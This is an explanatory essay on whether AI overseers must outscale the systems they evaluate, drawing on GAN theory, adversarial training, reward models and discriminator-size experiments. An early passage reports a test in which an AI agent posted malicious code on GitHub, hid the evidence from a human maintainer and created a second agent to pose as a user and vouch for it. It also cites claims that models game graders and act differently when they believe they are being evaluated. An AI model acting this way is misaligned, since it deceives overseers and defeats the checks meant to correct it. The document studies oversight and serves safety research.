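# Must overseers outscale the systems they evaluate? Evidence from adversarial training

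## What does it mean for an overseer to outscale the system it evaluates?

Developers train many AI systems by having a person or another model score their outputs, then using an algorithm to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer is called the overseer, or evaluator. Both terms also cover any person or model whose judgment of a system's outputs helps to select or approve that system. The system under evaluation is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than from example answers.

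The arrangement works as long as high scores go to good outputs. But the training algorithm has only the score to go on, so it reinforces an overrated output as strongly as one that deserves the same score. Whether the evaluator should therefore be bigger than the policy, or at least more capable, depends on what "bigger" means. It also depends on evidence that researchers have gathered since 2013, mostly for other purposes, from contests between neural networks and from attempts to make networks err.

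Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human ratings, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of the worry, shared by Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, is that training rewards a high score rather than real help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading as they grow more complex (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the agent encountered a human maintainer, it hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

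The maintainer was effectively an overseer, but the episode does not show whether a more capable one would have caught the agent. Christiano seems to expect better overseers to help only temporarily. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as thinking that better graders will help for the next few model generations. One difficulty is that a system can notice that it is being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

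### The GAN game

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a clear case of one network judging another. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator, D, receives a sample x, either from the generator or from a collection of real data, and estimates the probability that x is real. Training pushes the discriminator to tell the two sources apart and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator mistakes for real data. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

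Both networks train on a single quantity, the value function V, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real data and is highest when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1. The second is an average over generated samples and is highest when the discriminator gives them a probability near 0. Training alternates between k updates of the discriminator and one update of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. They also suggested using a modified generator objective in practice, because the original provides too little gradient when the discriminator assigns generated samples a probability very close to 0.

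To find the best possible discriminator, hold the generator fixed and write p_gen for the distribution of its samples. The value function is then an integral over all possible samples:

$$V = \int \left[ p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \right] dx$$

If D can take any value at each x, independently of its value elsewhere, it is enough to maximise the bracket one point at a time. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_gen(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when a(1 − y) = by, that is, when y = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum:

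$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Suppose that at some point real samples have density 0.3 and generated samples have density 0.1. The discriminator's best output there is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If it receives equal numbers of real and generated samples, this is the probability that a sample near that point is real. Other outputs score worse. With natural logarithms, the bracket is about −0.225 at 0.75, −0.277 at 0.5 and −0.262 at 0.9.

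The generator can use that number, because dividing D* by 1 − D* gives the ratio of the data density to the generator's density. Here the ratio is 3, so the generator is producing a third as many samples near this point as it should. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) calls estimating this ratio the key mechanism of GANs and says the discriminator is in this respect more like a teacher than an adversary. If the generator raises its density to 0.3, the best discriminator's output falls to 0.5. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. The generator therefore does best against a perfect discriminator by reproducing the data distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and does no better than chance.

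The derivation assumes that D(x) can be chosen independently at every x. A real network has a finite number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and changing its output at one point changes it at others. The range of functions a network can represent is its capacity, which researchers usually approximate by counting parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator converges to the data explicitly requires both networks to have "enough capacity" and the discriminator to reach its optimum at every step. The proof does not establish how much capacity is enough or whether the discriminator needs more than the generator.

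GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the real data. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. A generator may produce many images with the same colours, for example, or several views of the same dog. He suggests that the cause is the order in which the two networks are optimised. A generator facing a fully optimised discriminator must match the whole distribution, but one that is fully optimised against a fixed discriminator does best by mapping every noise value to the sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that sample, the generator moves to another, and this cycle can repeat without converging.

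### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A second body of evidence concerns networks that classify inputs while someone tries to fool them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image by choosing a barely perceptible change that maximised the network's error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different data. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an optimised input makes a model err.

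Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial examples take little computation to produce. Their method computes, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the network's error, and moves every pixel a fixed distance ε in that direction. The changes are tiny, but each pushes the error up, so their combined effect can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. A maxout network, a type in use at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

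They tested a remedy called adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs optimised to make it err and renews those inputs as the model changes. The error rate on adversarial examples fell to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images. However, the improvement may not be due to training alone, because Goodfellow and colleagues had also widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and the 89.4% figure appears to come from the narrower one. This difficulty in separating the effects of size and training method recurs throughout the evidence on scale.

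Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input with correct label y, L for the loss (a measure of error), and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the defence, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. This resembles the GAN game, with the classifier as the evaluator and the attacker as the policy. But the attacker here starts from a real input and may change it only slightly, whereas a generator can produce anything.

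### Reward models and human feedback

Language models are evaluated during training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score in place of a human judge. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference, so if one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty normally discourages the policy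 from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model is usually a further-trained copy of the instruction-following model, so in the standard method the evaluator and the policy start out at about the same size, although the method doesn't require this.

A reward model's scores are a proxy reward, meant to approximate a reference called the gold reward. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Because human judgments are expensive, experimenters often use a large reward model to supply the gold reward and train a smaller one to imitate it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this set-up, which dates from 2023, as a simulation of imitating a "very large" human reward model.

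A generator in a GAN learns in much the same way. Goodfellow calls it "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", because the generator never works from the real data and receives only the discriminator's response to its samples. He also notes that the generator has access to the gradient of its reward, which gives the direction in which each sample should change, and that the reward shifts as the discriminator learns. An RLHF policy usually receives only the score. Its evaluator may be fixed, with weights frozen while the policy trains, or co-trained, with developers updating it on the policy's new outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes co-training as an iterative process that uses the updated language model and additional human feedback.

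### Four meanings of scale

A "larger" overseer may mean one with more parameters. The capacity ratio, which is the evaluator's capacity divided by the policy's, is then easy to estimate. For example, a reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 70 billion give a ratio of 0.1. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a different quantity. Two networks of equal size can differ tenfold in training compute if one was trained on ten times as much text.

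Compute per judgment is a separate measure of scale, and it can increase without adding parameters. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator that reads a 1,000-token answer and returns a score therefore uses about 14 trillion operations. If it first writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses ten times as many, about the same as a 70-billion-parameter evaluator that scores the answer directly.

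Finally, an overseer can outscale a system in measured capability, or performance on tests. The difference between two systems' test performance is the capability gap, and it need not track their difference in size. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which weighs a proposal to pace AI development by pretraining loss, provides some of the clearest recent figures. Pretraining loss reflects how well a raw language model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Lower is better, and larger training runs generally lower it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of overall capability.

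| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on an index of general ability, presumably because of its later training and the reasoning it writes before it answers. GPT-4.5, which Lambert describes as too large to serve to millions of users, has by far the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. An overseer built on GPT-4.5 would outscale o3 in pretraining but be less capable. It might still judge o3's work well, since the index does not measure judging.

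Later training can raise a model's capability while adding little to the other quantities. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small open model OLMoE from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining.

Human overseers are hard to compare with models by scale. In experiments with gold rewards, a very large model stands in for the human, and a smaller model imitates it. Hinton, in Field's account, compares human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Both comparisons are defensible. No reward model can have more authority than people on what they prefer, but that authority does not help them spot a flaw in work they cannot follow.

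### Necessity, sufficiency and further gains

The requirement that overseers outscale the systems they evaluate combines three questions, and people often treat evidence on one as evidence on another.

A good counterexample would show that an overseer need not be larger than the system it evaluates, at least in the setting the example came from. In such a case, a policy would train on feedback from a smaller evaluator and keep improving according to a held-out evaluator, which gives the policy no feedback and is used only to check whether its gains are real. Common practice is weaker evidence. Goodfellow observed in 2016 that discriminators were usually deeper than generators, and he offered two explanations. Discriminators may need the extra depth to estimate the density ratio well, or mode collapse may have kept generators from using the capacity they had, so people saw little point in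 enlarging them. Only the first explanation would support a rule about overseers. Some people hold a stricter version of the rule, that the system must never overtake its evaluator at any point in training, so an evaluator that is larger only on average would not satisfy it.

Even if an overseer must be larger than the system it evaluates, being larger may not be enough. A network with ample capacity can still fail because it has never trained on the kind of output that fools it, as was true of the maxout network before adversarial training. It may also have learned from poor labels, or use too little compute on each judgment to take advantage of its capacity.

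Testing whether extra size still helps once the overseer is as large as the policy requires a series of experiments that vary the ratio of overseer to policy capacity from below one to well above it and hold the rest of the training fixed. The benefit might level off near equality, continue to grow, or reverse. This matters in practice to a developer whose reward model already matches its policy, because the money for a bigger evaluator could instead pay for longer reasoning per judgment or new human comparisons.

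## What can a discriminator of limited size fail to notice?

Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof assumes a discriminator with enough capacity. Suppose instead that the discriminator has n parameters, and that no setting of them separates the generator's samples from real data better than chance. Whether the generator's distribution must then be close to the real one depends on which generators are possible, and part of the answer relies on an unproved assumption from cryptography.

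### Measuring distance with and without a discriminator

Answering this question requires a measure of distance between distributions that does not depend on any particular discriminator. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a poor choice because it takes its maximum value whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close they are. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the space of possible images, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. If a generator shifted every real image by a vector of length 0.01, its distribution would be at Wasserstein distance 0.01 from the real one.

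The same number has a second definition, in terms of functions f that score images:

$$W(p,q) = \sup_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} \big( \text{average of } f \text{ under } p \; - \; \text{average of } f \text{ under } q \big)$$

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. The Wasserstein distance is the best score a discriminator with unlimited capacity can achieve if its function must be 1-Lipschitz. A real discriminator can compute far fewer functions. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) replace the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions with the set of networks that have a given architecture and n parameters, and call the resulting measure the neural net distance.

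A discriminator's output can be treated as its probability of answering "real". If it sees equal numbers of real and generated samples, even the best discriminator at a neural net distance of ε answers correctly with probability 1/2 + ε/2, which is 55% for ε = 0.1.

### How much variety can n parameters enforce?

Arora and colleagues proved that the neural net distance can be small even when the generator's output lacks almost all the variety in the real data. Their example is a generator that outputs, with equal frequency, only m images drawn at random from the real distribution. If m is of the order of n log n / ε², then almost certainly no discriminator with n parameters separates this generator's output from the full distribution by more than ε.

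The argument is easiest to follow for discriminators with outputs between 0 and 1. Start with a single discriminator, chosen before anyone draws the images. Its average output over the m images is an ordinary sample average, like a poll of m voters, so it probably lies close to the average over the whole distribution. A standard concentration bound makes this precise:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\text{sample average} - \text{true average}| > \varepsilon/2\,\right] \le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

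The generator has to fool every discriminator, though, and n real-valued parameters have infinitely many settings. The proof handles this with a finite net. It assumes that all parameter vectors lie in a ball of radius 1, and that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the output on any image by at most Lr. There is then a net of at most (1 + 8L/ε)ⁿ discriminators such that every discriminator's parameters lie within ε/(4L) of a member's.

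The union bound finishes the proof. The probability that at least one member's sample average is off by more than ε/2 is no larger than the sum of the members' separate probabilities:

$$2\left(1 + \frac{8L}{\varepsilon}\right)^n e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The probability that any discriminator in the net has an error above ε/2 is negligible once m is a little larger than (2n/ε²) ln(1 + 8L/ε). A discriminator outside the net differs from its nearest member by at most ε/4 on every image, which adds at most ε/4 to the error for each of the two averages. The total error is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε for every discriminator at once.

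The number of discriminators to fool grows exponentially with n, but the chance that any given one succeeds shrinks exponentially with m, so m has to grow only about as fast as n. The paper's general bound also has n inside the logarithm, which gives the n log n. L appears only inside the logarithm, so even a very steep dependence on the parameters increases the required m only slightly.

For a discriminator with n = 1,000,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, n log n / ε² is 1,000,000 × 13.8 / 0.01, or about 1.4 billion images, with constants dropped. Keeping the constants in the simplified proof, with L = 1,000, gives about 2.3 billion. Doubling the discriminator to two million parameters raises the first figure to 2.9 billion, and halving ε instead raises it to 5.5 billion.

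A generator with 1.4 billion distinct images would not look collapsed to anyone browsing its output. CelebA, a set of face photographs that Arora and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 200,000. But the number of distinct modes in a distribution can grow exponentially with its dimension, and 1.4 billion is then very few. Arora and colleagues work out the case of a Gaussian distribution scaled so that a typical point has length 1. Two independent points lie about 1.41 apart, and a new point is almost certain to lie at least 1.2 from every point the generator can produce, unless it can produce exponentially many. The Wasserstein distance between the Gaussian and the generator's distribution is therefore at least 1.1, not far below the distance between two independent points. In a few thousand dimensions, this bound easily holds for a generator with 1.4 billion points.

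Only a larger discriminator raises the bound, since neither the generator's size nor the capacity ratio appears in it. A discriminator with a million parameters can enforce the same limited variety whether the generator has a thousand parameters or a trillion. More real data would not raise the bound either, because the proof still works if the discriminator trains on far more than m images.

However, the theorem concerns a distribution, and a network still has to produce it. A plain table of 1.4 billion colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, would hold about 4.2 trillion numbers, some four million times the discriminator's capacity. Arora and colleagues construct a generator that can fool the discriminator for any target distribution, but it is even larger than the table. It combines about n log n / ε² small generators, each producing roughly one image, with a selector that switches on one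 of them at random. With n parameters in each small generator, the total is about n² log n / ε², or 1.4 quadrillion in the example. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a generator smaller than its discriminator could also fool it.

The proof requires a bounded training objective, but the logarithm in the original GAN objective is unbounded near zero, so the result applies to a slightly modified version that practitioners often use. The theorem also does not guarantee that a discriminator will detect a generator with fewer images.

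### Discriminators built for one family of generators

A discriminator of unlimited size would detect the missing variety if it also had unlimited data. With a realistic amount of data, it would prefer a generator that had memorised the training images to a perfect one. Arora and colleagues showed that two separate samples from the same high-dimensional Gaussian are at least 1.1 apart in Wasserstein distance. A perfect generator would therefore look bad, because it produces a new sample, while the memorising generator's distance from the training images would be close to zero.

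Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, proposed a way between these two failures. A discriminator does not have to detect every wrong distribution, only the wrong distributions that its generator can produce. Their condition, restricted approximability, holds for a set of discriminators F and a family of generators if every pair of distributions p and q from that family satisfies

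$$W(p,q)^{\alpha} \;\lesssim\; d_F(p,q) \;\lesssim\; W(p,q), \qquad 1 \le \alpha \le 2$$

Here d_F is the best score that any discriminator in F achieves, and ≲ hides constants, which may depend on the dimension. The left-hand inequality implies that a generator with a low score is close to the data, so it cannot have dropped many modes. The right-hand inequality implies that a high score always reflects a real difference between the generator and the data. Since the discriminators also have limited capacity, the score on a finite sample stays near its true value.

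The required discriminator size varies a good deal with the family of distributions. For Gaussians in d dimensions, Bai and colleagues need only a single unit, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. This unit has d + 1 parameters, while the Gaussian has d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. In 100 dimensions, the discriminator has 101 parameters and the Gaussian has 5,150, a capacity ratio of 0.02.

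This is a counterexample to the idea that a discriminator must be the larger network, although Gaussians are about as simple as a generator's output can be. The small discriminator's score can also understate the true distance by a factor of √d, which is 10 here, and by more if the distribution is much wider in some directions than others. The guarantee applies only to the best unit in the set, so training has to find that unit again each time the generator changes.

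Generators that are themselves neural networks are harder. Bai and colleagues begin with networks that can run backwards: ℓ layers, each with an invertible d × d weight matrix and a smooth, increasing activation function. Running the network backwards recovers the noise that produced an image x, and the change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of x:

$$\log p(x) = \log \varphi\!\left(G^{-1}(x)\right) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

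where φ is the density of the noise. The reversed network has the same shape as the original, so a network with at most one extra layer can compute log p(x). The discriminator subtracts two such networks to get log p(x) − log q(x). The difference between this quantity's average under p and its average under q is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between p and q, one in each direction. For these generators that sum is at least a constant times the square of the Wasserstein distance, which gives the left-hand inequality with α = 2.

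Such a generator has ℓ(d² + d) parameters, and the discriminator has about twice as many because it consists of two networks of that size. With five layers and 100 dimensions, the generator has about 50,500 parameters and the discriminator about 101,000. A discriminator with about twice the generator's parameters and at most two more layers is therefore enough to rule out this kind of mode collapse, though the proof does not show that a smaller one would fail.

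The data requirement is much heavier. With N training samples, the sampling error is of order √(d⁴ log N / N) when all the noise variables have the same scale. Reducing it to 0.1 in 100 dimensions takes about 260 billion samples with constants dropped, and even a perfect training score would then guarantee only that the Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.3. The estimate may well be loose, but the number of samples it calls for grows as a power of the dimension rather than exponentially.

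Natural images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the number of pixels, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions is usually infinite. Bai and colleagues therefore blur both distributions slightly with random noise. The discriminators they then need have a size polynomial in the dimension and in the inverse of the blur, but the exponent is not explicit, so the result gives far weaker guidance on size than "twice as large".

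They also tried ordinary networks on points along two curves in the plane, a circle and a spiral. The generator and discriminator each had two hidden layers of 50 units, about 2,800 parameters, and the discriminator made ten updates for each generator update. The neural net distance and the Wasserstein distance rose and fell together, so specially designed discriminators may not always be necessary. However, this result may not carry over to images, which have far more than two dimensions.

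Most of the theory assumes that the real distribution belongs to the generator's family. It also depends on restricting that family because, as Bai and colleagues point out, arbitrary networks can probably implement pseudorandom functions, which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

### Small generators that fool much larger discriminators

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. It is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, proved that if local pseudorandom generators exist, a constant-depth generator network can fool every discriminator of polynomial size and steepness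 even though its output distribution is far from the target in Wasserstein distance.

In the simplest version, the target distribution is uniform over strings of d bits, each +1 or −1. The generator takes a shorter seed of s random bits and applies the local pseudorandom generator to it. Each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so a network of constant size can compute that bit.

The output is far from the target because s bits can produce at most 2ˢ strings. With s = 50 and d = 200, the generator reaches about 10¹⁵ of roughly 10⁶⁰ possible strings. Two different strings are at least 2 apart, so matching the target would require moving nearly all the probability a distance of at least 2.

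Discriminators of polynomial size fail because a successful one could be used to break the pseudorandom generator. If such a network gave noticeably different average outputs on the two distributions, comparing its output with a suitable threshold would turn it into a yes-or-no test. A Boolean circuit of polynomial size could carry out that test and break the generator, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is secure.

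Chen and colleagues extend this to continuous data. They read groups of output bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1, then feed those numbers into a second network that turns uniform noise into the target distribution. The target can be any distribution that a constant-depth network of polynomial size can generate from uniform noise, provided that no distribution on only 2ˢ points comes close to it. They argue that any reasonable distribution of real-world images is diverse enough to meet that condition. The failure therefore occurs even when another neural network can generate the target perfectly.

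The generator in the example with the list of 1.4 billion images was enormous, but this theorem shows that a small generator can also exploit the discriminator's limits. The discriminator's size can be the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the generator's, and it can still fail once the seed is long enough. No capacity ratio that grows only polynomially is safe against every generator. The theorem is asymptotic, so it can't be used to predict the outcome for a particular pair of networks, such as one with a million parameters and one with ten million.

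An exponentially large discriminator would be enough, because a network of that size with one hidden layer can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. The neural net distance would then essentially equal the Wasserstein distance. A discriminator that large could, for example, store the generator's output for every possible seed and check whether a sample is on the list.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment using a well-known candidate for a local pseudorandom generator, proposed by Oded Goldreich. It computes each output bit by applying the same simple rule to a few randomly chosen seed bits. Their version used 50-bit seeds, 200-bit outputs and a rule that combines three bits with the logical AND of two more. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units and up to about 160,000 parameters, and none did better than guessing at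 telling the outputs from random bits. Standard training failed to find a distinguishing test, although one exists, since a computing cluster could try all 2⁵⁰ seeds.

If no feasible algorithm can tell the output from the target, the difference may not matter. Chen and colleagues themselves say that such samples should be good enough for people and for any later use that runs in polynomial time. On that view, the Wasserstein distance is too strict a standard, and a better one would account for the computation needed to detect a difference.

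### Does the cryptographic assumption still hold?

Nobody has proved that local pseudorandom generators exist, and Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect a proof to be hard. If someone proved, without assumptions, that a particular generator with only slightly more outputs than inputs fools even constant-depth discriminators of slightly more than linear size, the proof would also settle a long-standing question about the power of simple circuits. The best available evidence that local generators exist is therefore that attacks keep failing, though several recent attacks have come close enough to need checking.

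Subexponential-time algorithms were already known to distinguish the outputs of local pseudorandom generators from random strings, as *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) notes. These algorithms take more than polynomial time, so they do not contradict the GAN theorem. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) still describes Goldreich's construction as an influential candidate, and cites a conjecture that a five-bit rule resists polynomial-time attack.

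In *On the Common Bias of Majorities*, D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal (2026) attacked generators whose rule includes a threshold on many seed bits. They broke most of the parameter sets in one recent collection and those of another proposal. Their attack runs in polynomial time with a noticeable advantage if the number of bits in the threshold grows in proportion to the seed length n. Locality requires that number to be a fixed value a, and the advantage is then n^(−n/a), which is vanishingly small.

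Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, came closer, because their attack works at constant locality. Cryptographers had conjectured that a rule combining parity with a majority vote would be secure whenever the connections between seed and output bits form a good expander, meaning that every small group of output bits draws on almost entirely separate seed bits. Hair and Sahai used a construction found by OpenAI's Codex to build good expanders on which a polynomial-time test breaks the generator. The test exploits the special structure of those expanders, whereas Goldreich's candidate, as Chen and colleagues use it, has random connections. The conjecture still stands for random connections, and Hair and Sahai rely on that case for a new encryption scheme.

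That scheme hides one of the breakable patterns inside a much larger random one. Someone with the key, which gives the pattern's location, can recognise the generator's output in polynomial time, but if the scheme's assumptions hold, even circuits of subexponential size cannot do so without the key. A small evaluator with the right information could therefore succeed where a far larger one without it fails, and we could not tell this from their parameter counts.

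*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent AI-found results on cryptography concern lattice-based encryption, so they do not bear on the assumption. As of early December 2026, the assumption has been neither proved nor broken. It is also fairly robust, because the GAN theorem needs only one secure local generator to exist and does not depend on any particular candidate.

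### Would training find these generators?

Mathematicians built each of these bad generators by hand, from a list of images or a pseudorandom function. Training instead produces a generator through many small updates that each follow the discriminator's gradient. Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to arrive at their construction, and suggest that the training process may itself avoid such solutions. Arora and colleagues likewise caution that the existence of a winning generator does not mean that training would easily find it. Neither paper proves that training avoids bad solutions.

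Bai and colleagues' positive result has the same gap. It guarantees variety in the generator's output if training reaches a low score against the best discriminator in the set, but it leaves open how to reach that score efficiently.

Real GANs may well not reach the situation these theorems describe. Bai and colleagues observe that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's samples from real data, so the generator has learned to fool the discriminator it trained with but not the best one available. They conjecture that GANs lack variety in practice because of this incomplete optimisation rather than a shortage of capacity or data, although they describe the observation as anecdotal. Follow-up tests for duplicates among generated images confirmed that variety is missing, which fits either explanation. Separating the two requires experiments that change only the discriminator's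 size.

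## What happens in practice when the discriminator is smaller or larger than the generator?

Experiments that vary the relative size of the two networks began in 2017, soon after the first theory. In most of them, a larger discriminator led to a better generator. The results are less consistent on whether a larger generator also helps and on how to divide a fixed number of parameters between the two networks, partly because the experiments use different measures of success.

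### Counting distinct images

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests for the lack of variety that the support-size theorem allows. Nobody can compare hundreds of thousands of generated pictures by eye, so the test relies on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, a batch drawn from N equally likely images will probably contain a duplicate once the batch size is near the square root of N.

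To run the test, an experimenter draws a batch from the generator, has a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any pair is a duplicate. If N images account for a share ρ of the generator's output, a batch of M images contains a duplicate with probability

$$\Pr[\text{duplicate}] \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M^2\rho}{2N}\right)$$

For 115,000 equally likely images and a batch of 400, the right-hand side is 50%.

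Arora and Zhang tested DCGAN, an early and widely copied image GAN, on the CelebA face photographs. Batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size gave them a rough upper limit of 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of photographs in CelebA. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, not far from the 83% expected if the generator drew evenly from 115,000 faces. The closest training photographs to the duplicated faces showed visibly different people, so the generator had not simply memorised its training data.

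The test can mislead if some images are much more common than others. A generator that produced one face 10% of the time and otherwise had unlimited variety would fail it, though Arora and Zhang reasonably count that repetition as a fault in itself. The paper also does not report how often an inspector would call two real photographs of the same person duplicates, which would have been a useful control. CelebA shows only about 11,000 people, so 400 real photographs would include roughly seven such pairs.

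Arora and Zhang then changed only the discriminator's size. DCGAN uses convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, and each filter produces one channel of output. They built discriminators of eight widths, with between 16 and 128 channels in the first layer. The number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths, so the largest discriminator had about 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The diversity of the generator's output, again measured as the square of the batch size needed to find a duplicate, grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. Arora and Zhang suggest that beyond some point extra width adds little capacity unless the network also gets deeper.

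The theorem would predict near-linear growth if training drove generators to its limit, but the absolute numbers are much too small for generators to have reached it. A DCGAN discriminator of ordinary size has around 3 million parameters, for which the theorem's formula gives more than 4 billion images at ε = 0.1. The test found at most 160,000. Even allowing for the constants the formula omits, the trained generators had far less variety than a discriminator of that size might be able to enforce.

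Other results in the same paper suggest that size is only part of the explanation. ALI, a GAN with an additional network that maps images back to noise, had a discriminator roughly the same size as DCGAN's, but duplicates became likely only in batches of 1,000 faces, which implies about a million distinct faces. A third model, trained on the ten object classes of the CIFAR-10 image set, produced duplicate cars and frogs in batches of 50 but duplicate birds and ships only in batches of 500, a hundredfold difference in estimated variety within a single model.

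Arora and Zhang call the size experiment a "crude first test". It does not show whether a small discriminator fails because it cannot represent the missing variety, or because it can represent that variety but does not learn it.

### Discriminators that give the generator no feedback

*Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Adlam, Weill and Kapoor, 2019) provides a way to separate these possibilities. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability. The measured divergence is the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones. The discriminator must be 1-Lipschitz, so apart from sampling error, this divergence cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance.

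The experiments used one generator architecture throughout and varied the number of channels in the discriminator's layers from 8 to 256, which changed its parameter count roughly a thousandfold. Training ran for 500,000 steps on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and CelebA, with one update of each network per step.

In each run, Adlam and colleagues also trained what they call an auxiliary discriminator. It had the same architecture as the original and trained at the same time, on the same images and with the same loss, but it started from different random weights and passed no gradient to the generator. After the run, they trained more discriminators from scratch to tell the generator's samples from real images. Some had the original's architecture, and others had a fixed 64 channels. All of these extra discriminators, including the auxiliary one, are held-out evaluators.

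When the original discriminator had few channels, the generator drove the divergence that discriminator measured to zero, the same value random scoring would give. The divergence measured by the auxiliary discriminator did not fall. Each measurement is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, so the higher one is closer to the true distance. For example, if the original discriminator measures 0 and the auxiliary measures 0.5 on a large enough sample, the distance is at least 0.5 and the generator still has much to correct.

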